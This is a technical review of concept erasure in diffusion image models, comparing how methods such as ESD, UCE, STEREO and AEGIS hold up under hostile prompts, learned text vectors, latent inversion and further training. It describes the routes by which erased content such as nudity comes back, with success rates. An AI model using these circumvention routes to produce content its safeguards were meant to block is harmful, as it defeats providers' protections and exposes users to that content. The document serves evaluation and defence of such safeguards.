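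Erasure results on newer models need to be compared with the unedited model. Kumar and colleagues report that their classifier recognised the requested artistic style in only 32% of pictures from unedited FLUX, so 68% already lacked it. After UCE edited the model to remove styles, 67% lacked it, so by this measure UCE removed no style. The baseline for objects is much better, since the classifier recognised 95% of them before any edit. UCE suppressed the erased object in 87% of pictures and reduced accuracy on other objects to 82%, while BLOCK suppressed it in 93% and kept the others at 97%.

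## Removal or suppression: what it means for a concept to be erased

A concept is suppressed if it no longer appears in images from ordinary prompts but the model can still generate it. It is removed if the model can't generate it from any input tested, so a claim of removal is only as strong as the tests behind it. ESD's drop from 796 nudity detections to 134 fits either description. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) points out that earlier evaluations mostly measured suppression under particular text prompts.

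When a model answers an ordinary prompt for an erased concept with a picture that lacks it, the concept may have been removed or only suppressed. Suppose a developer edits a model so that the word "church" has the same effect as a meaningless string of letters. Asked for a church, the model still returns a coherent picture, perhaps of a lake or a kitchen, because a diffusion model generates some probable image whatever the prompt. A model trained from scratch on data without anything like a church would also return a coherent picture of something else, but the edited model can still draw churches as well as before.

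Generating more pictures helps only a little. In the edited model, the prompt "church" gives the same results as an empty prompt. If one in 1,000 of those pictures shows a church, a test with 100 pictures will find no churches about 90% of the time.

In legal and policy debates, the same words can refer to training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses "removal" for eliminating the effect of particular training examples and "suppression" for keeping content out of a model's outputs. Retraining from scratch without the examples achieves removal but does not guarantee suppression. A model that never trained on a copyrighted picture of Spider-Man might still draw something that resembles him, because models generalise beyond their examples.

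### Redirecting the prompt or lowering the likelihood

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, propose two mechanisms by which an edit could work. Bayes' rule shows the difference:

$$p(x\mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$$

How likely a diffusion model is to produce a picture depends on how probable the picture is without any prompt and how well it matches the prompt. Guidance-based avoidance changes how the prompt steers the model and has little effect on the unprompted probability. Destruction-based removal lowers that probability for pictures of the concept.

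For example, suppose churches make up 1% of a model's unprompted pictures, and the probability of matching the prompt "church" is 0.9 for a picture of a church and 0.001 for any other picture. Churches then make up 90% of the pictures for that prompt. An edit that lowers this probability to 0.001 for churches brings their share down to 1%. An edit that instead makes churches 1,000 times rarer among unprompted pictures brings their share down to 0.9%.

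The two edits look the same until they are tested on a different input. Suppose a description of a steeple and an altar originally matched churches as well as the word "church" did, and the first edit did not affect the description. It would still produce churches 90% of the time after the first edit, but only 0.9% after the second.

### Seven methods under different probes

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, RECE, gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO, which is designed to withstand hostile prompts. They erased ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They generated over 100,000 pictures.

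Their probes are designed for a tester who has the model's weights. Some search for a text input that brings the concept back. Others provide visual context, such as a picture with a missing area or one that the original model has partly denoised. A third group changes the sampling by adding extra noise or using a classifier's gradient.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives its accuracy on concepts that nobody had erased.

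| Method | Ordinary prompts | Searched text vectors | Original model makes first 10 of 50 steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |

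All seven methods look successful on ordinary prompts. But when given text vectors found by search, the model edited with UCE drew the erased objects almost as often as unrelated ones. The three methods that best resisted this search also damaged unrelated concepts the most.

No probe was strongest for every method. Searching over prompts instead of text vectors recovered less from ESD-x (21.0%) but more from gradient ascent (6.5%) and task vectors (10.3%).

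STEREO looks close to removal until the original model makes the first ten steps. Those early steps determine a picture's overall structure, so the original model may have drawn enough of the object for almost any model to finish it. However, gradient ascent damaged unrelated concepts about as much as STEREO did, yet the objects appeared in only 3.2% of the pictures it completed. A partly finished picture is therefore not enough by itself to bring the object back, which suggests that STEREO left more of the concept in place than gradient ascent did.

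The test with missing areas is harder to interpret. The classifier recognised the object in 78% of pictures completed by the original model and in 62–69% of those completed by the edited models. But the missing area covered only about a fifth of each picture, so the visible part may explain much of the classifier's success. Lu and colleagues also computed CLIP scores for the filled-in area alone, which were 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO.

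Even the choice of sampler affects how often erased objects reappear. On ordinary prompts, they almost never appeared with a standard deterministic sampler, but a standard sampler that adds fresh noise produced them in 13% of pictures from ESD-u, 17% from UCE and 20% from ESD-x. With extra noise, these rates rose to 28%, 22% and 31%, though that test kept the best of 24 attempts per prompt, which may account for some of the increase.

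Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods avoid a concept without destroying it. As they increased the strength of erasure, gradient ascent and task vectors gradually degraded the concept into something similar, while ESD switched more abruptly to a variety of other pictures. The division between avoiding and destroying a concept is not absolute, since STEREO and task vectors resisted inputs found by search better than they resisted some kinds of visual context.

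### Why training on negative guidance redirects

ESD's training target suggests that it may suppress a concept without removing it. For the concept's name, the target replaces $p(c\mid x)$ with $p(c\mid x)^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the strength of the erasure, and leaves $p(x)$ unchanged. The loss does not train the model to make the concept less likely without a prompt or under a different description. If the erased concept is "church", a model could reach zero loss and still draw churches for every input except that word.

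The edited model generates its own training images, which may reinforce this. Once the model has learned to steer away from churches, few of these images look like churches, so training has little effect on what it predicts for a half-formed church. That would help explain why the ESD models often completed objects that the original model had begun.

The result depends on more than the loss, because training also changes weights that other inputs use. Text vectors found by search brought objects back about twice as often with ESD-x, which edits only the layers that take in the prompt, as with ESD-u, which edits the rest of the image network. The gradient ascent loss comes closer to lowering $p(x)$ for pictures of the concept, but it also spoils other pictures.

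### The cost to similar concepts

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that this damage is unavoidable when concepts share internal representations. They record the activations, or intermediate values, that prompts produce in one cross-attention layer. The activations that lead to pictures of a concept form its region. Let $\kappa$ be the share of the target's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. Their theorem states

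$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, across all prompts, that the model still produces the erased concept, and $\gamma$ bounds how far the edit moves the activations for other concepts on average. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the probability of producing a concept can change as the activations move. The theorem also assumes that a successful edit moves the erased concept's activations by at least some minimum distance.

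They estimate the overlap at 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles, so with the same $\varepsilon$ and $L$, the minimum disturbance is 3.3 times as large for dogs. The theorem does not prove visible damage, because an activation can move without ruining a picture. But in their experiments, STEREO's score for preserving similar concepts was 32% after erasing castles and 2% after erasing dogs.

None of the thirteen methods tested both erased a concept thoroughly and preserved similar concepts well, so a developer who wants to remove "dog" may also lose puppies and labradors. Averaged over five targets, STEREO let the concept return through indirect prompts in 3.5% of cases but preserved only 18% of similar concepts. SEOT, which changes the prompt's text vectors during generation, preserved 85% but let the concept return in 24.5% of cases.

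### Whether suppression is enough for a hosted service

A provider that runs its model on its own computers may not need to remove a concept from the weights. Its users normally cannot insert text vectors, change the sampler or supply a partly denoised latent. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) found suppression reliable for basic prompts. Its concept reproduction rates above 90% came from tests with full access to the model and inputs other than ordinary text. The provider can also check prompts and finished pictures, limit the number of requests and close accounts. If these measures keep the concept out of the pictures users receive, removing it from the weights would mainly make other pictures worse.

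This argument depends on how well suppression holds for the inputs users do control. Ordinary text can defeat suppression. After ESD erased "horse", Wang and colleagues still got horses from prompts that mentioned a jockey or a racetrack but not the animal. Some services also let users upload a picture and replace part of it, which provides the kind of visual context Lu and colleagues tested.

A concept that seems erased after a few attempts to recover it may also reappear after many more. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, searched for prompts that would bring sexual content back in edited versions of SD-Turbo, a fast image model. With 100 queries, the success rate was 0% for both UCE and ESD. With 10,000 queries, it reached 65% for UCE and 8% for ESD, and neither rate had levelled off. A test with 100 queries is therefore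 a poor guide to what someone could recover with 10,000, though these figures do not measure what a customer could achieve, because one of the search methods uses the model's weights.

Whether suppression is enough also depends on the purpose of the erasure. Suppression with regular testing can be adequate for stopping customers from making certain pictures. But if a person has asked the provider to delete their photographs from the training data, keeping their face out of the outputs does not fulfil the request. Bogen and colleagues add that removal may be necessary for illegal material in the training data, but would still not be sufficient. A provider also loses the protection of hosting if it later publishes the weights.

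### What evidence could establish removal

A probe can refute a claim of removal by bringing the concept back, but a failed probe rules out only the inputs tested. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, for example, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) had access to both the original and edited weights, and added signals from the original model to the edited model's activations. Their main probe recovered almost nothing of the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, but a simpler signal, the average difference between the original model's activations with and without the style, brought back the brushwork.

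*PROBE* (2026) illustrates how much a probe can miss. On CogVideoX-2B, a video model, a classifier originally recognised the requested object 56% of the time. The probe raised the rate to 35% when a negative prompt was in use and to 10% after a method that changes the weights. A negative prompt does not change the weights, so the model could still draw the objects as well as before. Yet the probe recovered only about three-fifths of the original rate, so the 10% may also understate what remained after the weight edit.

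A probe that brings back an erased concept can also mislead, because the probe itself may supply the missing information. Searching for a text vector that produces the concept resembles personalisation, in which a user teaches a model a new object from example pictures. The signals in the audit by Shi and colleagues came from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. They therefore claim only that the edited model still responds to such signals, and do not say how much of the concept it has retained.

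Their results also show why a probe needs a fresh test. Of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, 40 met their criterion for recovery, including 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity. But they counted whichever of two versions of the probe did better on the same test scenes, and earlier test results had influenced the design. For cats erased with UCE, the probe recovered the concept in 76% of pictures in the original test. In a new test with settings fixed in advance, it did so in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), while random signals recovered the concept in none.

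If removal meant that no input could produce the concept, almost no model would qualify. With small enough steps and a smooth network, a deterministic sampler maps starting noises to images one to one, so some starting noise leads to any given picture. A random draw may practically never produce that noise. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TINA+* that even a randomly initialised model, which has learned nothing, can be made to reproduce a target concept. A useful definition therefore has to specify which inputs count and how likely they are.

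Mansi and colleagues take this approach with a statistical guarantee. They define a neighbourhood of text vectors around the concept's name and a probability distribution over it. Let $p^*$ be the chance that an input drawn from this distribution produces the concept. From a finite number of samples, their method calculates a bound $\hat B$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(p^* \le \hat B + \epsilon\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

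where $\epsilon$ is an allowed error and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. Exact certification would require testing infinitely many inputs with a perfect detector.

Their bounds were on average 16.2% higher than the usual attack success rates. Some of that gap is expected because an upper bound has to allow for sampling error and the classifiers' mistakes. The guarantee is about a probability over the chosen inputs, so a bound of 1% would still permit a few inputs that work every time. It does not cover visual context, altered sampling or further training, which can restore erased concepts.

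A more informative test would run the same probes on the edited model and on one trained from scratch without the relevant pictures. If both needed equally unusual inputs and produced the concept equally often, the edited model would have no detectable advantage from its earlier training. This would still not prove that the concept is gone, but it would account for information that the probes themselves supply. Few developers could afford to retrain a large model, though the comparison is feasible for small ones.

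### Whether an edit reveals what it erased

An edit to a model's weights can reveal which concept was erased. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that receives the original and edited weights and a list of candidate words, but not the erasure method or the number of erased concepts. A result counted as correct only if the program named every erased concept and no others.

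For ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the program was correct for all models with one or three erased objects and for 94% of those with five. For UCE it was always correct, even with 20 objects. Results on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 were similar. Comparing pictures from the two models worked much less well, identifying 82% of single objects erased with ESD but only 16% of the objects in sets of five.

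The finding applies when the original weights are public and the erased concept is on the list of candidates. It does not show that the edited model can still draw the concept, which anyone could generate with the original weights anyway. But the edit can also reveal which concepts the provider chose to erase. If a provider erased the likenesses of people who had asked for protection, publishing the edited model could expose who had asked.

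## Robustness: hostile prompts and further training

A safety control is robust if the forbidden content stays out of the pictures when someone tries to bring it back. Robustness depends as much on what that person can access as on the control itself. A control may withstand hostile prompts on a hosted service but fail within minutes once someone can train the model further, so any claim of robustness has to include the level of access assumed. The table shows which controls could hold in principle.

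| Access | Controls outside the weights | Edited weights | Weights trained without the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent to a hosted service | Can hold | Can hold | Can hold |
| Any input to downloaded weights | Cannot hold | Can hold if the edit removed the concept | Can hold |
| Further training | Cannot hold | Can only raise the cost | Can only raise the cost |

Any of these controls can work on a hosted service if it is good enough, but someone who downloads the weights can leave out every control that is implemented in separate code.

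Further training is harder to defend against, because a model can learn even a concept it has never seen from a few example pictures. No edit to published weights can prevent this. A developer can only aim to make an erased concept as hard to restore as an unfamiliar one is to teach, and to stop it from returning by accident during harmless training.

### The same hostile prompts for every defence

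*Decoupled Safety Control* compares weight edits and safe guidance on hostile prompts meant to produce nudity. The tester could send any text to Stable Diffusion 1.4 but could change nothing else. The published prompt sets were Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts), UnlearnDiff (116) and MMA-Diffusion (1,000). A prompt counted as successful if NudeNet gave the resulting image a probability of nudity above 0.6.

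| Defence | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 81% | 96% | 25.04 |
| ESD | 46% | 42% | 63% | 27.38 |
| RECE | 18% | 28% | 65% | 33.94 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48% | 63% | 88% | 36.47 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion with Decoupled Safety Control | 9% | 6% | 17% | 32.68 |
| SAFREE | 28% | 35% | 60% | 25.29 |
| SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow | 5% | 16% | 42% | 23.73 |
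| SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5% | 14% | 17% | 20.95 |

In the first two sets, ESD stopped roughly half of the prompts that worked on the unprotected model, and in the last set it stopped about a third. Safe Latent Diffusion stopped hardly any of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. The combination in the last row was the best overall. Its FID was better than the unprotected model's, but its CLIP score was about one point lower.

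Every defence faced the same hostile prompts, and nobody adapted them to the defence under test. The figures therefore show how well each defence stops prompts already in circulation, which is a real threat to providers because users can copy prompts from one another. But an attacker targeting a particular defence can start with the published prompts and improve those that fail, so the rates in the table probably understate how often such an attacker could succeed.

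Decoupled Safety Control took its settings from separate calibration prompts, so they were not tuned directly on the test prompts. The small numbers are another reason for caution. The 2.5% rate on the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts represents two successes, and two more would have doubled it.

Five doctoral students also judged the pictures from the MMA-Diffusion prompts without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 13% of the pictures from the best combination unsafe, slightly fewer than NudeNet did. For Safe Latent Diffusion with Safety-Guided Flow, they rated 44% unsafe, compared with NudeNet's 30%. Decoupled Safety Control still did better in the human ratings, but NudeNet had missed much of the nudity that the competing method let through.

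Reused prompts may also work less well on a different model. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, ran three published prompt sets on unprotected models. On average, 93% of the prompts produced nudity with Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 43% did with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The newer model may generate less nudity in general, or the prompts may exploit quirks of the older model's text encoder. A low rate on a new model is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless the unprotected model is given the same test.

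### Prompts adapted to the defence

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ordinary prompts for nudity, then with versions of these prompts optimised against the edited model. This kind of optimisation requires access to the model's weights. It raised the share of prompts that produced nudity from 20% to 76% for ESD, and from 15% to 65% for AdvUnlearn, a method designed to resist hostile prompts.

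Someone using a hosted service can't optimise prompts against weights they can't see, but they can try many prompts and keep the ones that work. Their success rate therefore probably lies between the rate for reused prompts and the rate for optimised ones. Few comparisons measure this case.

Li and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the word used for the erasure. They compared the noise predictions for "nudity", "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". In the original model, the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were similar, while those for the other three words were quite different. Erasing "nudity" with ESD greatly changed the predictions for the first two words but changed those for the other three much less. A prompt related to those three words can therefore still produce the forbidden pictures.

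### Training against a simulated adversary

Hardened erasure tries to close these gaps during training. A program repeatedly looks for text inputs that still produce the concept and then trains the model to suppress it for those inputs too. In general form, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta\;\Bigl[\,\max_{c\,\in\,N} R_\theta(c) + \lambda\,D(\theta)\Bigr]$$

Here $R_\theta(c)$ measures how strongly the edited model still produces the concept for the input $c$, and $N$ is the set of inputs that the simulated adversary may use. $D(\theta)$ measures the damage to other pictures, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that damage.

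For example, suppose the concept appears in 5% of pictures when the prompt uses its name, but in 40% and 70% when the prompt uses two other descriptions. Ordinary erasure trains only on the name, where little is left to gain. Hardened erasure trains on the 70% description until its rate falls below 40%, then moves to the other description. Each round lowers the highest rate but also changes the weights further, which can spoil more pictures.

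*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces AdvUnlearn. Adding the simulated adversary clearly worsened image quality, so the method also trains on a selected set of harmless prompts whose pictures should stay the same. Models resisted hostile prompts better when the method changed the text encoder instead of the image network. The hardened encoder also works with other diffusion models without new training.

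This convenience has a drawback when a developer publishes the weights. The image network keeps everything it learned, so the protection disappears if someone runs the network without the hardened encoder. Editing the text encoder can therefore suppress a concept on a hosted service but cannot remove it from a published model.

*R.A.C.E* (2024) builds on ESD by training against a simulated adversary that slightly changes the concept's text vector. Changing the vector at a single noise level is enough to bring the concept back, so training can focus on one level at a time. STEREO, which Lu and colleagues tested, alternates between searching for inputs that restore the concept and erasing it again.

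A model hardened against simulated attacks may still fail on inputs that those attacks did not include. *SuMa* (2025) reports that text vectors learned from pictures still recover erased concepts from AdvUnlearn and RACE. STEREO withstands this test but produces lower-quality images. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that computing time is another limit, since a thorough search for hostile inputs at every update is slow and a quick search finds weaker ones. Its method, S-GRACE, uses the meanings stored in CLIP's text encoder to find strong inputs quickly and erases a concept in four minutes, but it also remains vulnerable to learned text vectors.

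### A better concept to subtract

AEGIS keeps ESD's training target but replaces the concept's name in the subtracted term with a text vector. It keeps adjusting this vector so that the original model's prediction for it stays close to both the original and the edited model's predictions for the name. Li and colleagues believe that the vector moves towards the centre of the group of related meanings, and that subtracting it therefore affects synonyms too.

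This explanation is a hypothesis, but the change clearly helped. With the new vector and nothing else changed, the success rate of optimised prompts against ESD fell from 76% to 26%. Adding the vector to AdvUnlearn lowered the rate from 65% to 6%.

The other part of AEGIS limits the damage without a set of harmless prompts. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_r = \theta - \theta^*$ the distance that the weights have already moved from their original values. If the next update would move the weights further in the same direction, the method replaces $g_e$ with

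$$\hat g = g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

where $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two weights, the first has moved by 1, and $g_e = (-3,4)$. Training steps go against the gradient, so the next step would increase the first weight even more. With $\omega=1$ the formula gives $(0,4)$. The step then leaves the first weight alone and changes only the second. The method starts with a small $\omega$, which leaves the early updates free to erase the concept.

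Li and colleagues prove that this rule still reduces the erasure loss, but they assume a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. The next table gives attack success rates for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 under three published tests.

| Model | P4D | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 83% | 16.70 |
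| ESD | 88% | 73% | 70% | 18.18 |
| UCE | 94% | 80% | 33% | 17.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80% | 65% | 60% | 19.34 |
| STEREO | 46% | 14% | 7% | 18.27 |
| SalUn | 20% | 11% | 7% | 33.62 |
| AEGIS | 12% | 8% | 4% | 17.43 |

SalUn, which retrains the weights that matter most for the concept, was the closest competitor, but its FID was about twice that of the unedited model. Li and colleagues applied every method to the image network, which put AdvUnlearn at a disadvantage because it works better on the text encoder.

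Farashah and colleagues found much lower attack success rates for AdvUnlearn, averaging 1.4% on three sets of reused prompts. Their own method, TEA, also edits the text encoder. It trains a second network to distinguish prompts for the concept from similar harmless prompts, and trains the encoder until that network can no longer tell them apart. Training takes about five seconds with 250 pairs of prompts. The average attack success rate with TEA was 1.1%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA lowered the rate from 43% to 7%.

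Their comparison also measured the trade-off with image quality. Five of the eleven methods kept the average attack success rate below 5%, and TEA had the best FID of those five. Every method with a better FID than TEA let through more than 30% of the prompts.

### Inputs other than text

Many users of image models supply more than a prompt. They may add a text vector learned from their own pictures, or start from a noised version of a picture they want to edit. *M-ErasureBench* tests whether erased concepts return through such inputs.

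The benchmark covers ESD, UCE and the hardened method Receler on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erased concepts were the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. For each class, the researchers used five short prompts with 30 starting noises each, then used an object detector to count the pictures that contained the object. The unedited model drew the object in 96% of pictures for ordinary prompts.

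| Input | Edited weights needed | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | No | 27% | 19% | 15% |
| Hostile prompt | No | 67% | 37% | 15% |
| Text vector learned on the original model | No | 41% | 36% | 12% |
| Text vector learned on the edited model | Yes | 91% | 90% | 56% |
| Latent computed with the original model | No | 57% | 95% | 79% |
| Latent computed with the edited model | Yes | 93% | 95% | 94% |

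Receler's hardening worked against hostile prompts, which produced no more objects than ordinary prompts did. It protected partially against learned text vectors and hardly at all against latents. In this test, a latent is the starting noise from which the model would reproduce a given picture. The rates in the table are for latents combined with an empty prompt.

The high rates for latents are less damaging than they look, because each latent already contains information about its source picture. To get an airplane back, the tester must already have a picture of one. The result shows that the edited models do not block the reconstruction or editing of forbidden pictures, but not that they can generate new ones from scratch. The failure to block is still serious for a hosted service that lets users upload pictures for editing.

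M-ErasureBench also proposes a remedy, IRECE, which uses cross-attention at one step of sampling to find where the erased object is forming and replaces that area with fresh noise. With latents computed on the edited models, IRECE lowered the rate from 93% to 35% for ESD, from 95% to 54% for UCE and from 94% to 42% for Receler. But anyone with the edited weights could run the model without IRECE, so it can help only a hosted editing service.

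### Erasure without a prompt

ESD trains only the prediction for the concept's name, but a latent with an empty prompt uses the unconditional prediction. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, therefore train both. They begin with pictures that show the concept and edit each one to remove it, for example by adding clothes to a nude figure. Let $x_t$ be the noised original and $x_{\text{ref}}$ the edited picture. The target for both predictions is

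$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This is the noise prediction that would lead the sampler from the noised original to the edited picture. Suppose one latent value is 2 in the original and 1 in the edited picture. If the factors $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ are 0.8 and 0.6 and the noise is 0.5, the noised value is $0.8\times2+0.6\times0.5=1.9$. The target is then $(1.9-0.8\times1)/0.6$, or about 1.83, and removing that much noise gives the edited value of 1. Unlike negative guidance, this target specifies what should replace the concept.

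For nudity, the training used 109 pairs of pictures. The next table compares three tests: the strongest of five that use hostile prompts, one that uses learned text vectors, and one that uses no text. The last two require access to the model's weights.

| Model | Hostile prompts, strongest test | Learned text vectors | Test without text | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70.5% | 3.5% | 42.4% | 14.0 |
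| ESD | 20.0% | 46.5% | 39.0% | 13.6 |
| UCE | 8.4% | 14.8% | 41.5% | 14.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.7% | 49.3% | 44.9% | 15.4 |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 0.7% | 47.5% | 15.7 |
| VisualErase | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.5 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO stopped nearly all hostile prompts, but without text they produced nudity about as often as the unedited model. Separate experiments on Van Gogh's style show that training the unconditional prediction accounts for most of the improvement on the test without text. The success rate on that test was 66% after training only the prediction for the prompt, and 2% after training only the unconditional prediction. Training both lowered it to zero but raised FID to 22.0. Adding a loss that protects the edited pictures brought FID down to 14.7.

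Xiang and colleagues developed both the method and the test without text, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. The column for learned text vectors can't measure how much of the concept an edit left behind, because the unedited model produced less nudity there than the model edited with ESD.

Measured attack success also depends on the detector. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flagged censored pictures, so they used a vision-language model that counts only recognisable explicit nudity. Under the P4D test, they report attack success rates of 41% for the unedited model and 0% for STEREO, while Li and colleagues report 100% and 46%. Rates from different papers therefore should not be ranked together.

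### Harmless further training

Many people who download a model train it further for ordinary reasons, such as improving its portraits. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this further training brings erased concepts back. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the edited models on randomly chosen pictures that did not show the erased concept.

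They ran four tests. The first erased 100 celebrities from the model and then trained it on pictures of other celebrities. The second erased the film character Iron Man, and the third erased cars, ships and birds together. The fourth erased self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, using I2P prompts especially likely to produce such content. Automatic detectors measured how often the erased content appeared before and after the further training. The table covers five of the seven methods. EraseDiff retrains the model, and MACE combines a closed-form edit with some training.

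| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 0% → 10% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 37% | 0% → 100% | 32% → 88% |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 0% → 10% | 83% → 91% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 10% → 27% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

Harmless further training almost completely undid ESD's erasure of celebrities and objects. UCE barely changed, but its erasure of unsafe content was weak to begin with, as 65% of the pictures were unsafe before the further training.

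The training pictures that Suriyakumar and colleagues call "seemingly unrelated" are unrelated only in a loose sense. The model that had forgotten 100 celebrities was trained on other celebrities, whose portraits draw on many of the same abilities. The experiments show that a forgotten concept can return without anyone intending it or showing the model a picture of it, but they don't show that training on landscapes would bring back faces.

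A small amount of further training can bring erased concepts back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps on 250 pictures brought some of them back. With ESD, the return became stronger as the number of erased concepts grew, but the other six methods showed no such pattern. With ESD, UCE and MACE, some erased objects also appeared unprompted in at least one of the object tests. For example, one model drew a car when prompted for an airplane.

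Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE resists further training because its formula maps the concept's name directly to a more general term and changes only cross-attention. The concept did not return when they trained a small set of additional weights after UCE, but it returned slightly when they trained all the weights. They did not isolate the reason, since UCE and ESD differ in both the target and the way the weights change.

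They also offer a mathematical explanation for a linear model, in which the noise prediction is a matrix times the noised image. Their theorem says that further training pushes the weights back into the erased directions if the training data overlap with those directions. A case with one direction shows why this falls short of an explanation. Let the prediction be $w\,x_t$, with $w=0$ after erasure. The gradient of the training loss at that point is

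$$-2\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\,x_t] = -2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

which does not depend on the training pictures at all. The weight grows because the model has to predict noise in every direction. If the new pictures contain nothing in the erased direction, the best weight is $1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, which treats everything there as noise and removes it. The weight has then returned but the concept has not. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence than the theorem.

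### Deliberate retraining

Liu and Zhang tested the harder case, in which someone trains the model to restore the concept. They erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then retrained the edited models either on example pictures of the object or with ESD's training method, using positive instead of negative guidance. A classifier measured how often the object appeared.

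| Method | Before erasure | After erasure | Retrained with positive guidance | Retrained with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 75% | 0.5% | 77% | 47% |
| UCE | 75% | 11% | 49% | 58% |

Retraining took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card for a cassette player, the only object they timed. UCE had withstood harmless training almost perfectly, but it lost much of its effect under this kind of retraining. So how well a method keeps a concept from returning by accident doesn't predict how well it resists someone trying to bring the concept back.

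Like the probes described earlier, retraining with pictures may itself supply what the edited model lacks, and results for artistic styles suggest that some of this happened. After ESD erased Caravaggio's style, retraining with pictures raised the model's similarity score for that style to 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the original model. This is a sign that the model learned from the new pictures, because recovering the erased knowledge should only return the score to about 0.23.

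Retraining with positive guidance is more informative because ESD's scores returned almost exactly to their original level for both objects and styles. However, the notation is unclear about whether the guidance comes from the edited model or the original one. If it comes from the original, this method also supplies the missing knowledge.

### Defences meant to survive further training

*Erased but Recoverable* (2026) defines erasure persistence as a concept staying suppressed after later fine-tuning. It finds that existing methods focus on erasing a concept and preserving other pictures, and give persistence little attention. Among the newer defences, the main experiments on AEGIS and VisualErase test hostile inputs but not further training, and Farashah and colleagues describe resistance to relearning as an open problem for TEA.

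The idea behind hardened erasure can extend to this case. The simulated adversary then trains the model instead of searching for a prompt. One simulated training step changes the weights to

$$\theta' = \theta - a\,\nabla L_c(\theta)$$

where $L_c$ is the ordinary diffusion loss on pictures of the erased concept and $a$ is the learning rate. The developer looks for weights $\theta$ with which the model still fails to draw the concept after this step, or after several such steps, and still draws everything else. Each step of the erasure now contains a small training run, so this costs far more than searching for a text vector.

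Farashah and colleagues point to one defence against relearning, the meta-unlearning method that Gao and colleagues presented in 2025. It ties the erased concept to related harmless ones, so training the model on the erased concept also damages the harmless concepts that relearning would build on. This makes the erased concept harder, but not impossible, to bring back.

Such a defence prepares the model only for the training runs that the developer simulated. Someone else may train for longer, with another learning rate, on other pictures or on a different set of weights. Liu and Zhang used between 200 and 500 training steps, and a defence that holds for 50 simulated steps might fail well before that. A useful test would measure how the success rate grows with the number of steps and compare that curve with the one for a model never trained on the concept. If the two curves match, the erasure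 works as well as any change to published weights can.

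## Which controls image generators in use rely on

Most of the experiments described so far used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022 that anyone can download, but many people now use generators that run on the developer's computers. People create 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's generators, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). The controls OpenAI describes are mainly checks on prompts and finished pictures, and OpenAI doesn't mention safe guidance or concept erasure. Developers may also use methods they haven't described.

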